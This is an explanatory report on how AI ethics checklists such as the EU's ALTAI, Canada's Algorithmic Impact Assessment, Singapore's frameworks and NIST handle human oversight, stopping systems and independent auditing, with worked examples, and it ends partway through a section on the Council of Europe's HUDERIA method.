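# Auditing and human oversight in AI ethics checklists: what they require and whether it can be done

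## What are AI ethics checklists, and where did their demands for auditing and oversight come from?

An AI ethics checklist is a list of questions that an organisation works through to judge whether an artificial intelligence system, such as software that ranks job applicants, meets ethical requirements. The best-known is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which the European Commission's appointed High-Level Expert Group on AI released on July 17, 2020. Its questions cover topics from privacy to energy use. A handful concern whether a person oversees the system, whether anyone can stop it, and whether outsiders could audit it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has since turned several of these into legal duties.

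### From principles to questions

AI ethics checklists came after many organizations had published principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents, though none appeared in all of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The documents agreed less than these counts suggest, because they used the same word for different things. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents, but in some it meant publishing source code and in others disclosing how a company uses data or how much it invests in AI.

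Neither human oversight nor auditing was prominent in this literature. Jobin and colleagues sorted what they read into eleven principles, and human oversight is not among them. The closest principle, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 of the 84 documents. Audits came up mainly as a means to transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose them, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions. This split is not very surprising, since a company that adopts a technical solution stays in charge and doesn't have to let outsiders look in, as it would for an audit.

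Nobody can act on principles directly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI ethics with medical ethics, whose four classic principles closely resemble those in the AI documents. He argued that principles work in medicine because the profession has a shared aim in the patient's health, a long history, ethics committees that settle hard cases, and licensing schemes and sanctions. AI development had nothing comparable. A developer told to be "fair" must choose among several conflicting meanings of the word, and general agreement that AI should be fair does not justify that choice. Each step from the principle to a working requirement needs its own justification.

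Morley and colleagues made a related complaint in *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice. They wrote that the field had concentrated too much on the "what" of ethical AI and not enough on the "how". Checklists are one attempt at the "how". They break principles into questions that a team has to answer about a specific system, and they can bring together people, such as lawyers and front-line staff, who might otherwise never discuss the system with each other.

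This only partly answers Mittelstadt. A question such as "is there enough human oversight?" leaves whoever fills in the form to decide how much is enough, and no licensing board oversees that person. Morley and colleagues noted in *Ethics as a service* (2021) that many of the available tools diagnose problems without prescribing what to do about them. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Madaio and colleagues, who studied AI ethics checklists, suggested that the checklists' main benefit may be to prompt discussion and reflection that would not have happened otherwise.

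The gap has not closed since. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts human oversight among the principles on which organisations and countries increasingly agree, so oversight at least has become more prominent. But the paper also says that putting principles into daily operation remains difficult, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare and law.

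### What a checklist is not

When a hospital buys software to sort chest X-rays by urgency, a principle gives it only a value to honour, such as respect for human autonomy. A checklist turns that value into questions, such as whether the radiologists have been trained to oversee the software.

A technical standard is more exact. Industry bodies or governments write specifications for a product or process, such as what the software's log has to record, and an engineer can check the software against them point by point. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes such standards. An impact assessment starts instead with the patients. The hospital works out what could happen to them, for example if the software ranks one group's scans too low, and what it could do to prevent that. European data protection law already requires this kind of assessment for some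 uses of personal data, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI advises organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start on ALTAI.

Regulators and courts can enforce a law, but not the other instruments, including ALTAI. In *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Commission says that neither the list nor the guidelines behind it create legal rights or obligations towards third parties. However, some of the privacy measures in ALTAI were already mandatory under EU law when the list came out, and other questions became mandatory later.

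### How the EU list came about

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and make recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, describes it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as part of the EU's AI strategy and a response to growing ethical questions about the technology. The 52 members came from companies such as Google, Airbus and SAP, from universities, and from organisations such as the consumer association BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now, so some of the text was bound to be compromise.

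The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the first version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on December 18, 2018. The group said it did not want to offer "yet another list of core values and principles for AI" and instead arranged the document in three layers, with fundamental rights and principles at the top, ten requirements for AI systems in the middle, and a preliminary assessment list, the most concrete layer, at the bottom.

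That draft already contains all three demands for control. Human oversight was a separate requirement, titled "Governance of AI Autonomy". The reasoning was that more autonomous systems need more testing and stricter governance, and that people who use AI at work must be free to depart from its recommendations. The preliminary list included questions about external audits and a stop button. At that stage, the stop button question applied only to systems that learn by themselves or make decisions autonomously.

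The High-Level Expert Group on AI said developers should make audits possible by recording each of a system's decisions and the process that led to it. An auditor can use such a record to trace how a decision came about, even when it doesn't show why the system made that decision. In 2018, the group thought auditability was achievable "to a certain extent" and that regulators would have to develop their own tools before they could audit systems.

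The draft received more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final Guidelines on April 8, 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and they set seven requirements. The first, human agency and oversight, means that people should remain able to make their own informed decisions and supervise the system. The other six are safety and technical robustness, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness (including diversity and access for people with disabilities), the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability for what the system does.

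The ten headings became seven mostly through merging. For example, the first heading combined oversight with respect for human autonomy, and the second combined safety with robustness. Societal and environmental well-being was a new heading. Auditing stayed under accountability.

The Guidelines contained a prototype of the revised assessment list, and the Commission invited organisations to test it. The pilot ran from June 26 to December 1, 2019. AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reported at its start that over 300 organisations had expressed interest, and the European Commission puts the final number of stakeholders at more than 350. They could fill in an online survey or send in examples of good practice, and the group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected organisations. The feedback showed, among other things, where the list still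 needed tailoring to particular settings.

The 2018 draft had promised tailored lists for four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling in law enforcement. The final ALTAI of July 2020 is instead a single general list, which organisations may cut or extend to suit their sector. It was released as a document and a prototype web tool. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends completing it with a team that includes developers, legal staff, managers and the people who will work with the system.

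ALTAI is a self-assessment tool, so the organisation evaluates its own system and nobody outside has to check the answers. In the disclaimer, the High-Level Expert Group on AI gives no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, and its members accept no liability for damage that results from relying on the list. They support its "broad direction" but do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. A completed ALTAI is therefore much stronger evidence that an organisation has considered the questions than that its system meets the requirements.

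### The terms behind the demands

ALTAI's glossary defines an audit as an independent examination of some required properties of a company, a product or a piece of software. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that an audit is systematic, relies on evidence and uses criteria set in advance. Audits can be internal, as when a restaurant's staff check their own kitchen against the hygiene rules, or external, as when the city's food inspector does the checking. Internal audits let a company find and fix faults early, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders place little trust in them, partly because companies rarely share the results. In a well-known external audit, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, an algorithmic tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour.

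Auditability means that the logs and documentation needed for an audit exist and that auditors can access them. People often confuse it with transparency and explainability. A shop that hangs its annual accounts in the window is being transparent. If the cashier can tell a customer in plain words why the bill came to 43 euros, the bill is explainable. The shop is auditable if it has kept its receipts and bank statements and would show them to a tax inspector, even if it shows the public nothing.

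The same holds for AI. Verma and colleagues stress that outsiders can in principle evaluate a system that is neither transparent nor explainable, although both qualities make the work easier. The High-Level Expert Group on AI relies on this when it assures companies that auditability need not mean opening their business models or intellectual property to everyone. It also relies on this when it names auditability as one of the measures that may have to compensate when nobody can explain why a model produced a given output, which means depending a fair amount on audits in the cases where auditors have the least information.

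ALTAI describes three forms of human oversight, any of which a bank could adopt if it uses AI to assess loan applications. With a human-in-the-loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, so a loan officer reviews each recommendation before the bank sends its decision to the applicant. With a human-on-the-loop, a person can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitors it in operation. The bank would send decisions automatically while a supervisor checks the refusal rates for anything unusual. With a human-in-command, a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and whether to use it. The bank's management might allow it for car loans but not for mortgages.

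According to ALTAI's glossary, human intervention in every decision cycle, the strictest-sounding form of oversight, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and governance a system needs. The definitions also cover only the ability to intervene, so a system could meet them even if the loan officer would not notice a bad recommendation.

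The main reason to doubt that human oversight works is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a closed road despite the sign. ALTAI addresses this problem as "over-reliance". A loan officer who approves whatever the system recommends adds nothing to the decision but still meets the definition of a human-in-the-loop.

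The AI Act calls the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If a software firm sells a program for screening job applications to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The distinction matters because the two share control. The firm decides whether the program keeps logs and has an off switch, while the chain picks the person who watches the program and decides how much time they get for each application.

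ALTAI's questions about control thus amount to demands for a person who oversees the system, a way to stop it, and the possibility of an audit. An organisation can easily write "yes" next to each, but the answers are true only if the overseer can catch errors and has the power to act on them, stopping the system does not itself cause harm, and an outside auditor has enough records and access to reach an independent verdict.

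## What exactly does the EU list ask about oversight, stopping and auditing?

Nine of ALTAI's questions bear directly on control. Five are under "Human Oversight" and cover the form of oversight, the training of overseers, the detection of harmful effects, the stop button, and extra measures for systems that learn or act by themselves. A question about over-reliance comes shortly before them, under "Human Agency and Autonomy". The other three are near the end of the list, under accountability. Two are about auditability and one is about outside auditors or advisers.

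An organisation can answer nearly all of these questions with a yes or a no, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not specify what evidence a "yes" requires. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, give a better idea of what that evidence might be. Their training materials, from an EU-funded project, include 119 measures for meeting ALTAI's requirements, developed from proposals by academic, policy and industry partners for real uses of AI. They don't present these as correct answers, since a measure that suits one setting may be useless in another. But an organisation that can show it has taken such a measure provides more evidence than one that only answers "yes".

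### Who oversees the system

The organisation first ticks which forms of oversight apply, and it may tick more than one. If it ticks human-in-the-loop, it commits to letting a person step in during every decision cycle. As evidence, it could produce a description of the workflow, the person's name or role, and records of the times they changed an outcome. If a loan officer has changed none of the last 10,000 recommendations, somebody should probably check why, although the system may have been right every time. Human-on-the-loop oversight should produce monitoring records, and human-in-command oversight should produce records such as the minutes of a meeting where managers decided not to use the system for mortgages.

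The question doesn't cover how many cases the overseer handles or how long they get for each one. A practice exercise from Prégent and Grinbaum shows how little a truthful tick can mean. A group of hospitals uses AI to help read chest X-rays. When the system finds nothing wrong and its confidence score is above 0.95, it drafts a report that the radiologist can accept with one click. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40% of reports this way. For these cases the screen shows the score and the draft, but highlights nothing in the image. A radiologist sees every case and can reject any draft, so the hospitals could honestly tick human-in-the-loop. But a single click falls short of the oversight described in Prégent and Grinbaum's list of measures, which involves "active review, validation, or challenge" of what the system produces.

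The training question is whether the overseers have had "specific training on how to exercise oversight", so a general introduction to the software doesn't count. The question names all three kinds of overseer, so a company that relies on a human-in-command has to train the managers who decide whether to use the system, which is easy to overlook. Good evidence would include course material on the system's known failures, attendance records and, ideally, trainees' results on a test of spotting faulty outputs. But the group sets no minimum length or content and doesn't ask whether overseers retrain when the system changes. The radiologists in the exercise get one short session before launch, and if that session covers oversight, the hospitals can answer yes.

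The organisation has to judge whether end-users might rely on the system too much and, if so, whether it has procedures to prevent this. Prégent and Grinbaum suggest an interface that discourages hasty approvals, a system that doesn't penalise people for rejecting its suggestions, and periodic reassessment of how much staff depend on it. The most convincing evidence would be a figure for how often users accept wrong outputs, but the group doesn't ask for one. An organisation that sees no risk of over-reliance doesn't have to describe any procedures.

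The High-Level Expert Group on AI places this question outside the "Human Oversight" section because it treats over-reliance as a threat to the autonomy of end-users, the people who ultimately use the system. The supervisor who watches a bank's refusal rates may not be an end-user, so the bank could answer all five questions under "Human Oversight" without considering automation bias in that supervisor.

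### Detecting problems and stopping the system

An organisation that says it has a mechanism to detect and respond to adverse effects commits itself to noticing harm and doing something about it. The harm may fall on end-users or on "subjects", the people whom the system's decisions affect, so an employer has to watch what happens to job applicants as well as to its own recruiters. Convincing evidence would be a figure that somebody monitors, a level at which they must act, and records of what they did when the figure reached it. One of Prégent and Grinbaum's measures works this way, using preset thresholds that alert a person or interrupt the system. But the group asks only whether the organisation has established "any" mechanism, so an email address for complaints that someone reads once a month would count.

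The question about stopping is whether the organisation has ensured a stop button or a "procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". The organisation can truthfully answer "yes" only if the control exists, someone with the authority to use it can reach it in time, and using it leaves nobody worse off than letting the system run. "An operation" could mean one action, such as a braking manoeuvre, or the whole service, so a company that can take its service offline overnight but can't interrupt an individual action could defend answering "yes" or "no". "When needed" doesn't specify who decides when to stop.

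The best evidence that a system can be stopped would be a record of a trial stop under realistic conditions, including how long it took and what happened to unfinished work. Under technical robustness, the group asks for "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors of any origin, and for procedures to trigger them. But the stop question lacks the word "tested", so an organisation could answer yes without ever having tried its stop button. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklist items of this kind with studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time to see whether they notice errors and intervene.

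Systems that keep learning pose a further problem, since the system in use may no longer be the one that the organisation tested. The question is whether the organisation took any specific oversight and control measures to reflect the system's self-learning or autonomous nature. A company could show a record of every version, a test that each update must pass before it goes live, and a way to return to an earlier version. Again, any one measure is enough for a "yes". It is also unclear which systems the question covers. The glossary defines an autonomous system as one that performs tasks with a high degree of autonomy, "without external influence", which gives a bank little help in deciding whether the question covers a system that sends out loan decisions automatically while a supervisor monitors it.

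### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The group's 2019 pilot version of the list included a follow-up to the stop question. According to *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, which reproduces part of the pilot, organisations also had to say whether the procedure aborts the process entirely, aborts it in part, or hands control to a person. The final list omits this follow-up.

The dropped follow-up would have revealed more about a system than the question that was kept. Suppose the hospitals in the X-ray exercise find a fault and stop their system. If it stops entirely, the hospitals need enough radiologists on duty to read every image unaided. If it stops in part, it might stop drafting reports but still highlight suspicious areas. If it hands control to a person in the middle of a task, that person has to be ready and know what the system was doing. Each of these takes different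 preparation, and a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the hospitals have thought about any of them.

The question about detection also became easier to answer. In 2019 the group asked which detection and response mechanisms an organisation had established, so the organisation had to describe them, but in 2020 the group asked only whether there were any.

The aims of the revision may explain these changes. After the pilot, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted a shorter list with questions that were easier to understand, no overlaps, and fewer adjectives open to interpretation. It removed only some of these adjectives, so organisations still have to decide for themselves whether their logging is "adequate" and whether they have a "proper" procedure for low-confidence results. In one respect the stop question is more demanding than in the 2018 draft, because it now applies to every system.

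### Auditability and outside audits

Under "Auditability", the list first calls for mechanisms that make an audit easier, such as a traceable development process, records of where the training data came from, and logs of the system's processes, outcomes, and positive and negative impact. Impact is the hardest of these to log. A bank already knows which applications it refused, but to record the harm of a wrong refusal, it would have to find out what happened to the applicant afterwards.

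A "yes" here is fairly easy to check. Someone can pick a decision from last year and ask a colleague who wasn't involved to work out which data and model version produced it. Prégent and Grinbaum go a little further, asking for logs from which outsiders could reconstruct a decision and documentation of every change to the model or data. The group doesn't say how detailed the records must be or how long the organisation should keep them.

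The other auditability question is whether the system "can be audited by independent third parties". This requires access as well as records. The best evidence would be a finished audit report or, failing that, a contract that lets an auditor examine the system, including any parts from suppliers. A supermarket chain that buys a program for screening job applications may keep excellent records of how it uses the program but be unable to promise an auditor access to the training data, which the software firm holds. An audit only has to be possible, not take place, and the group does not specify an auditor, criteria or a date.

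The text is also not quite consistent about what an audit is. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's glossary defines it as an independent examination that provides "third-party assurance", but the introduction to the auditability questions mentions evaluation by "internal and external auditors". An employee can be independent of the team that built a system but can't give third-party assurance. Under the looser wording, a company could count its own staff's review as an audit when it answers the question about mechanisms, but not when it answers the one about independent third parties. The group says that systems affecting fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones, should be open to independent audit, but it doesn't say whether internal auditors are enough for other systems.

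The group's proviso that information about business models and intellectual property need not always be "openly available" is also ambiguous, but it seems to refer to the general public, which does not include an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The glossary supports this reading, because it defines auditability as a system's ability to undergo an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes, and an auditor cannot assess an algorithm that the company refuses to show them. Still, the group never lists what an auditor must be allowed to see, so a company could take the proviso as permission to withhold such information from the auditor without breaking any explicit rule.

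Actual audits come up only under "Risk Management", where the organisation has to say whether it foresaw "any kind of external guidance or third-party auditing processes" for ethical concerns and accountability. Because of the "or", a company that has never had an audit can answer yes if it plans to hire a consultant for a workshop. A follow-up question about whether the outsiders stay involved after development is more useful, since many problems appear only once a system is in use. A signed contract, the outsiders' reports and a record of what the company changed in response would all support a "yes". Prégent and Grinbaum include the last as a separate measure, which requires audit findings to lead to corrections in the design.

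### What a completed list amounts to

An organisation that fills in the online version receives recommendations and a chart of how well it meets the seven requirements, by its own assessment. There is no pass mark, and according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, only the organisation can see these results.

Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, welcomed ALTAI as a step from principles to procedures, but found that it doesn't show how much each answer contributes to the chart. A user therefore can't tell how far a missing stop button lowers the result, or whether good answers elsewhere make up for it. They also objected that the assessment doesn't account for risk. A system that assigns seats on an aeroplane needs far less control than one that helps fly it, yet the tool applies the same standard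 to both. Finally, they pointed out that in ordinary auditing people don't assess their own work.

The result may also depend on who fills in the list. When Prégent and Grinbaum tested their exercises, participants with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Some groups agreed after comparing their reasons and others did not. This supports the High-Level Expert Group's advice to use a mixed team, but it also means two careful teams could answer the list differently for the same system.

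Radclyffe and colleagues still see a benefit for companies, because a company whose system fails after a strong result on the list can say it did everything that could reasonably be expected. That defence would be more persuasive if someone outside the company had checked the answers, and Radclyffe and colleagues acknowledge that independent audits would do more for trust.

### An early trial with automatic braking

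In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) worked through the whole list for a single system, the year after the list came out. The system, SMIRK, is a research prototype that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in the way. Because SMIRK was not a commercial product, they invented a supplier, Company X, that was developing it for a car manufacturer. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two others refined them with ethics in mind, and four from industry reviewed the result.

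When SMIRK's radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, SMIRK sends a camera image to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. A separate component, the "safety cage", rejects images that look too unlike the training data, and SMIRK then prompts the driver to take over. The authors worried more about braking for pedestrians who aren't there than about missing real ones, because a driver can still brake when SMIRK fails to, while a sudden stop for no reason may cause a rear-end collision.

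Several groups of questions did not apply to SMIRK. It communicates with other parts of the car, not directly with the driver, so the authors set aside the questions about mistaking a system for a human, becoming attached to it, or being manipulated by it. They left accessibility and communication with users to the car manufacturer. They excluded all the questions on society and the environment as too broad for a supplier of one component. They also excluded the question about redress, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for the car.

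The oversight questions did apply to SMIRK. The authors suggested a dashboard light to prevent over-reliance by showing whether SMIRK is working within the conditions it was designed for, though the manufacturer would have to decide whether to include one. They classified SMIRK as having a human-on-the-loop because it brakes without human approval. They also acknowledged that it has no procedure for aborting a decision in the moment, and concluded that it was therefore crucial to train Company X's developers in oversight. This makes the developers the overseers, even though only the driver is in a position to react.

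The developers may not be able to oversee much. The authors planned four versions of SMIRK. The two later ones store images, radar data and decisions and send them to the company, where engineers can investigate anything unusual. The first two have no network connection and neither store nor send this data. ALTAI's definition of a human-on-the-loop includes monitoring the system in operation, so the label is hard to justify for the first two versions. The last version also raises the issue of self-learning, because it retrains itself every night in the car. The authors proposed automated tests after each round of training to catch deterioration.

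The fallback plan has a similar weakness. SMIRK uses its camera only once a collision is less than four seconds away, so when the safety cage rejects the image, the driver has less than four seconds to understand the request and act on it. The authors left testing this plan to the safety certification process and didn't report how drivers respond.

Borg and colleagues nevertheless judged an ALTAI-compliant SMIRK possible, and thought appropriate safety and security certification would be enough. The list allows this conclusion because no single answer is decisive, and the words "when needed" let a developer argue that nobody needs to abort an emergency stop that is over in seconds. The judgement also concerns a design for a system still under development, and many of the answers describe what an invented company would do. It suggests that car engineers can understand the list and answer most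 of it from standards they already follow, but it is not evidence that anyone could oversee SMIRK on the road.

Borg and colleagues considered auditability essential but found the two questions about it largely redundant. The transparency section already covers whether an organisation can trace and explain a system's decisions, and in their view the auditability questions add only the perspective of third parties. They therefore recommended merging the two parts. The merger would change little for SMIRK, because Company X would need external auditors anyway for certification under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. A firm that sells recruitment software may have no such auditors. For that firm, the mention of third parties is probably the most valuable part of the auditability questions, since a company can keep thorough records without showing them to anyone.

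The authors ended with three recommendations. They wanted separate versions of ALTAI for the concept, development and operation of a system, with support for repeated assessments, because the current list often reads as if the product were already complete. They also wanted versions for particular industries, written by ethicists and engineers who work in them, much like the tailored lists promised in the 2018 draft. Finally, they wanted a clearer structure, with the long section on robustness and safety split up, overlaps removed, and each question given its own number.

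Nobody appears to have revised ALTAI since July 2020, and the European Commission still presents that version as final. In 2023, Radclyffe and colleagues described the expert group as disbanded but still hoped for another revision. Prégent and Grinbaum were still basing their training on the list in October 2026.

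## How do other checklists and frameworks handle the same three demands?

ALTAI uses the same questions for every system, whereas Canada's federal government scores each system and sets more duties for higher scores. Singapore, the Council of Europe, the US standards institute NIST and the international standards body ISO have published their own instruments. They differ mainly in how much they leave the organisation to decide and in who, if anyone, checks its answers.

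### How Canada turns answers into duties

A Canadian federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it can use software to make or support a decision about a person or business. This online questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about what the department does to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, sets out the duties that follow from the result. It binds departments but not companies. Canada still has no general AI law, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), and the privacy bill tabled in June 2026 deliberately omits AI, although it includes some obligations for automated decision-making.

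According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any system that contributes to a decision, even if the system only summarises an applicant's file or an officer signs off at the end. It covers a program that recommends approving or refusing a benefit, but not one that only checks whether the applicant is 18, if the regulations clearly set that limit. About 97 institutions have to comply, but the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes, does not.

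In an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, answers to the risk questions can add up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of that total is at impact level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and above that at level IV. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) assessed an AI assistant for the staff who resolve public servants' pay problems. In PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, the assistant scored 54 points, which the deduction reduced to 46, placing it at level II.

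The most important threshold lies between levels II and III. Under the April 2023 version of the directive, systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a human must make the final decision, and people must intervene at specific points in the process. The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept this threshold but said more about what people should do. Staff would be able to override the system at every level, and at levels III and IV they would also review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would have to record overrides and use them to find and correct problems. Such a record would show whether officers ever disagree with the system, which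 a tick next to "human-in-the-loop" in ALTAI does not.

Because the level depends on total points, a system could have the worst possible answer to every question about its impact on people and still not need a human to make the decision. Those questions account for at most 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about data. With no points elsewhere, the system would score 31%, which is only level II. In practice it would score other points too, but it would need about 35 of them to reach level III.

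The deduction for good mitigation answers can also move a system from level III to level II, for example by lowering its score from 95 points to about 81. Those answers don't have to include human control. In an older version of the questionnaire, the ability to override the system earned two mitigation points and a log of overrides earned one. If they are still worth about that much, a department could have neither and still get the deduction, since it can miss 15 of the 77 points.

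A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On the risk questions, however, it lowers the risk score of a department that knows little about its system. The Treasury Board team in charge of the assessment calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and the government has already revised the questions and scoring several times.

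Canada's April 2023 directive doesn't require departments to have a way of switching a whole system off, and an override changes only a single decision. The closest requirement, at levels III and IV, is to plan for the system being unavailable. This matters because a department that can no longer process claims by hand will hesitate to stop its software, even if it has a way to do so. The 2024 draft dropped this planning duty as a separate requirement.

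Outside review gets much more attention. Departments need a peer review before launching a system at level II or above, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out how it works. Levels II and III require at least one expert, while level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience. They first check the department's answers to the questionnaire, and if they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause until the department has dealt with them. They then examine matters such as data quality, fairness, security and, where possible, the model itself. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

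When a department buys proprietary software, the directive also requires the government to keep the right to access and test it for an audit, and the right to let outside parties audit it. A supermarket chain that buys recruitment software has these rights only if it negotiates them.

Still, the reviewers are not fully independent. The department chooses them and may pay them, and they can come from another part of government. The guide lists payment and professional ties among possible conflicts of interest, which reviewers must disclose and the department must assess. The department can also reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. Level I requires no peer review, so if a department underestimates the risk and ends up at that level, no outside expert has to check the answers that led to the rating.

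### How Singapore matches oversight to harm

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, January 2020) is voluntary and mainly for companies. It describes three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens, which is close to ALTAI's human-on-the-loop. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it, an arrangement with no equivalent among ALTAI's three forms of oversight.

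To choose among them, the organisation places its system in a two-by-two matrix of the likelihood and severity of harm. An online shop that recommends products can usually leave people out of the loop, because a bad recommendation does the customer little harm. The matrix doesn't assign a form of oversight to each box, so the organisation has to choose one. It should also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is feasible, which it is not in high-speed financial trading.

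The framework's guidance on stopping a system is mainly about safety-critical ones. A person should be able to take control of such a system with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or the system should shut down safely if human control isn't possible. This is more specific than ALTAI's stop question. On auditing, the framework recommends recording details such as where data came from and how the organisation processed it, but does not require an outside audit.

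AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that Singapore launched in 2022, lets a company back up its claims with technical tests of its own model's fairness, robustness and explainability. Human oversight is harder to test with software, so AI Verify uses process checks there, with documents from the company as evidence. The company can show the resulting report to customers, but the report doesn't certify that the system is safe.

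In January 2026 Singapore added a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and a person who had to approve each one would save little time by using it. The framework therefore recommends limiting what an agent can access and requiring human approval at checkpoints, such as before a payment or other action that is hard to undo. It also warns about automation bias and recommends having a way to take malfunctioning agents offline.

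### One benefits tool under both systems

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* contains the department's answers about a tool it used on a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims that might need recalculating. A machine learning model predicted whether recalculating each claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department could close the claims with no predicted change and prioritise the others.

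The tool scored 27 points. Fourteen came from questions about data, including four for using personal information and four for combining several sources. Replacing a human decision added only three. The effects on people's rights, health and finances added one point each, because the department judged them all to be small. The score put the tool at level II, which allowed it to close claims without a human decision but required a peer review.

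Singapore's matrix leads to a similar answer. The department estimated that a person whose claim the tool wrongly closed would lose a median of $300 and a mean of $900. The claims were old, and claimants could challenge the outcome. With harm this mild, it would probably be enough for a supervisor to monitor the results, and the tool's override function fits that role.

The two approaches give different results if the department uses a similar tool to refuse new claims. Someone who has just lost a job may be unable to pay the rent after a wrongful refusal, even if an appeal succeeds months later. Suppose the new tool gets 35 of the 52 impact points and 40 points from all other questions. Its total is 75 of 169, or 44%, so it remains at level II and may refuse claims on its own. In Singapore's matrix, the harm is now severe, even if it's unlikely. The framework doesn't require a particular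 response, but the department would find it hard to justify refusing claims without an officer's decision.

The two frameworks disagree because Canada adds its scores together, so low-risk answers about data can offset severe harm to a claimant, whereas Singapore's matrix keeps severity separate. Canada can also be the stricter of the two. A tool that makes trivial decisions with sensitive data from many sources could score above 50% in Canada and require a human decision, while Singapore's approach might call for only monitoring.

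Singapore's framework makes it easier than Canada's to justify skipping human review. An agency with a large backlog could argue that its officers can't feasibly review every refusal, and the framework allows it to take feasibility into account. A Canadian department at level III would have to apply to a government review board for an exception.

### NIST, the Council of Europe and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve rather than questions to answer. One outcome is that the organisation has mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and that people understand who is responsible for doing so. A hospital could supersede its X-ray software by having radiologists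 read the images, disengage it from one task, or deactivate it completely. The framework thus keeps some of the detail that ALTAI lost when the expert group cut its follow-up question about partial and complete stops. But this outcome doesn't cover a system that causes harm while doing exactly what its developers intended.

NIST wants organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes. For auditing, it wants regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. A company can therefore use only its own staff for these assessments, and NIST doesn't check whether it has done any of this.

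The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. It is a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors analyse the context, consult people whom the system may affect, judge the possible harms by their scale, scope, probability and reversibility, and plan how to reduce them. The method isn't binding, but it supports the Council's treaty on AI. Human oversight is one possible way to reduce a risk under HUDERIA, and the analysis can lead to a decision not to build the system. Stopping is cheapest at that point, but this option doesn't help an operator whose system goes wrong once it is in use.

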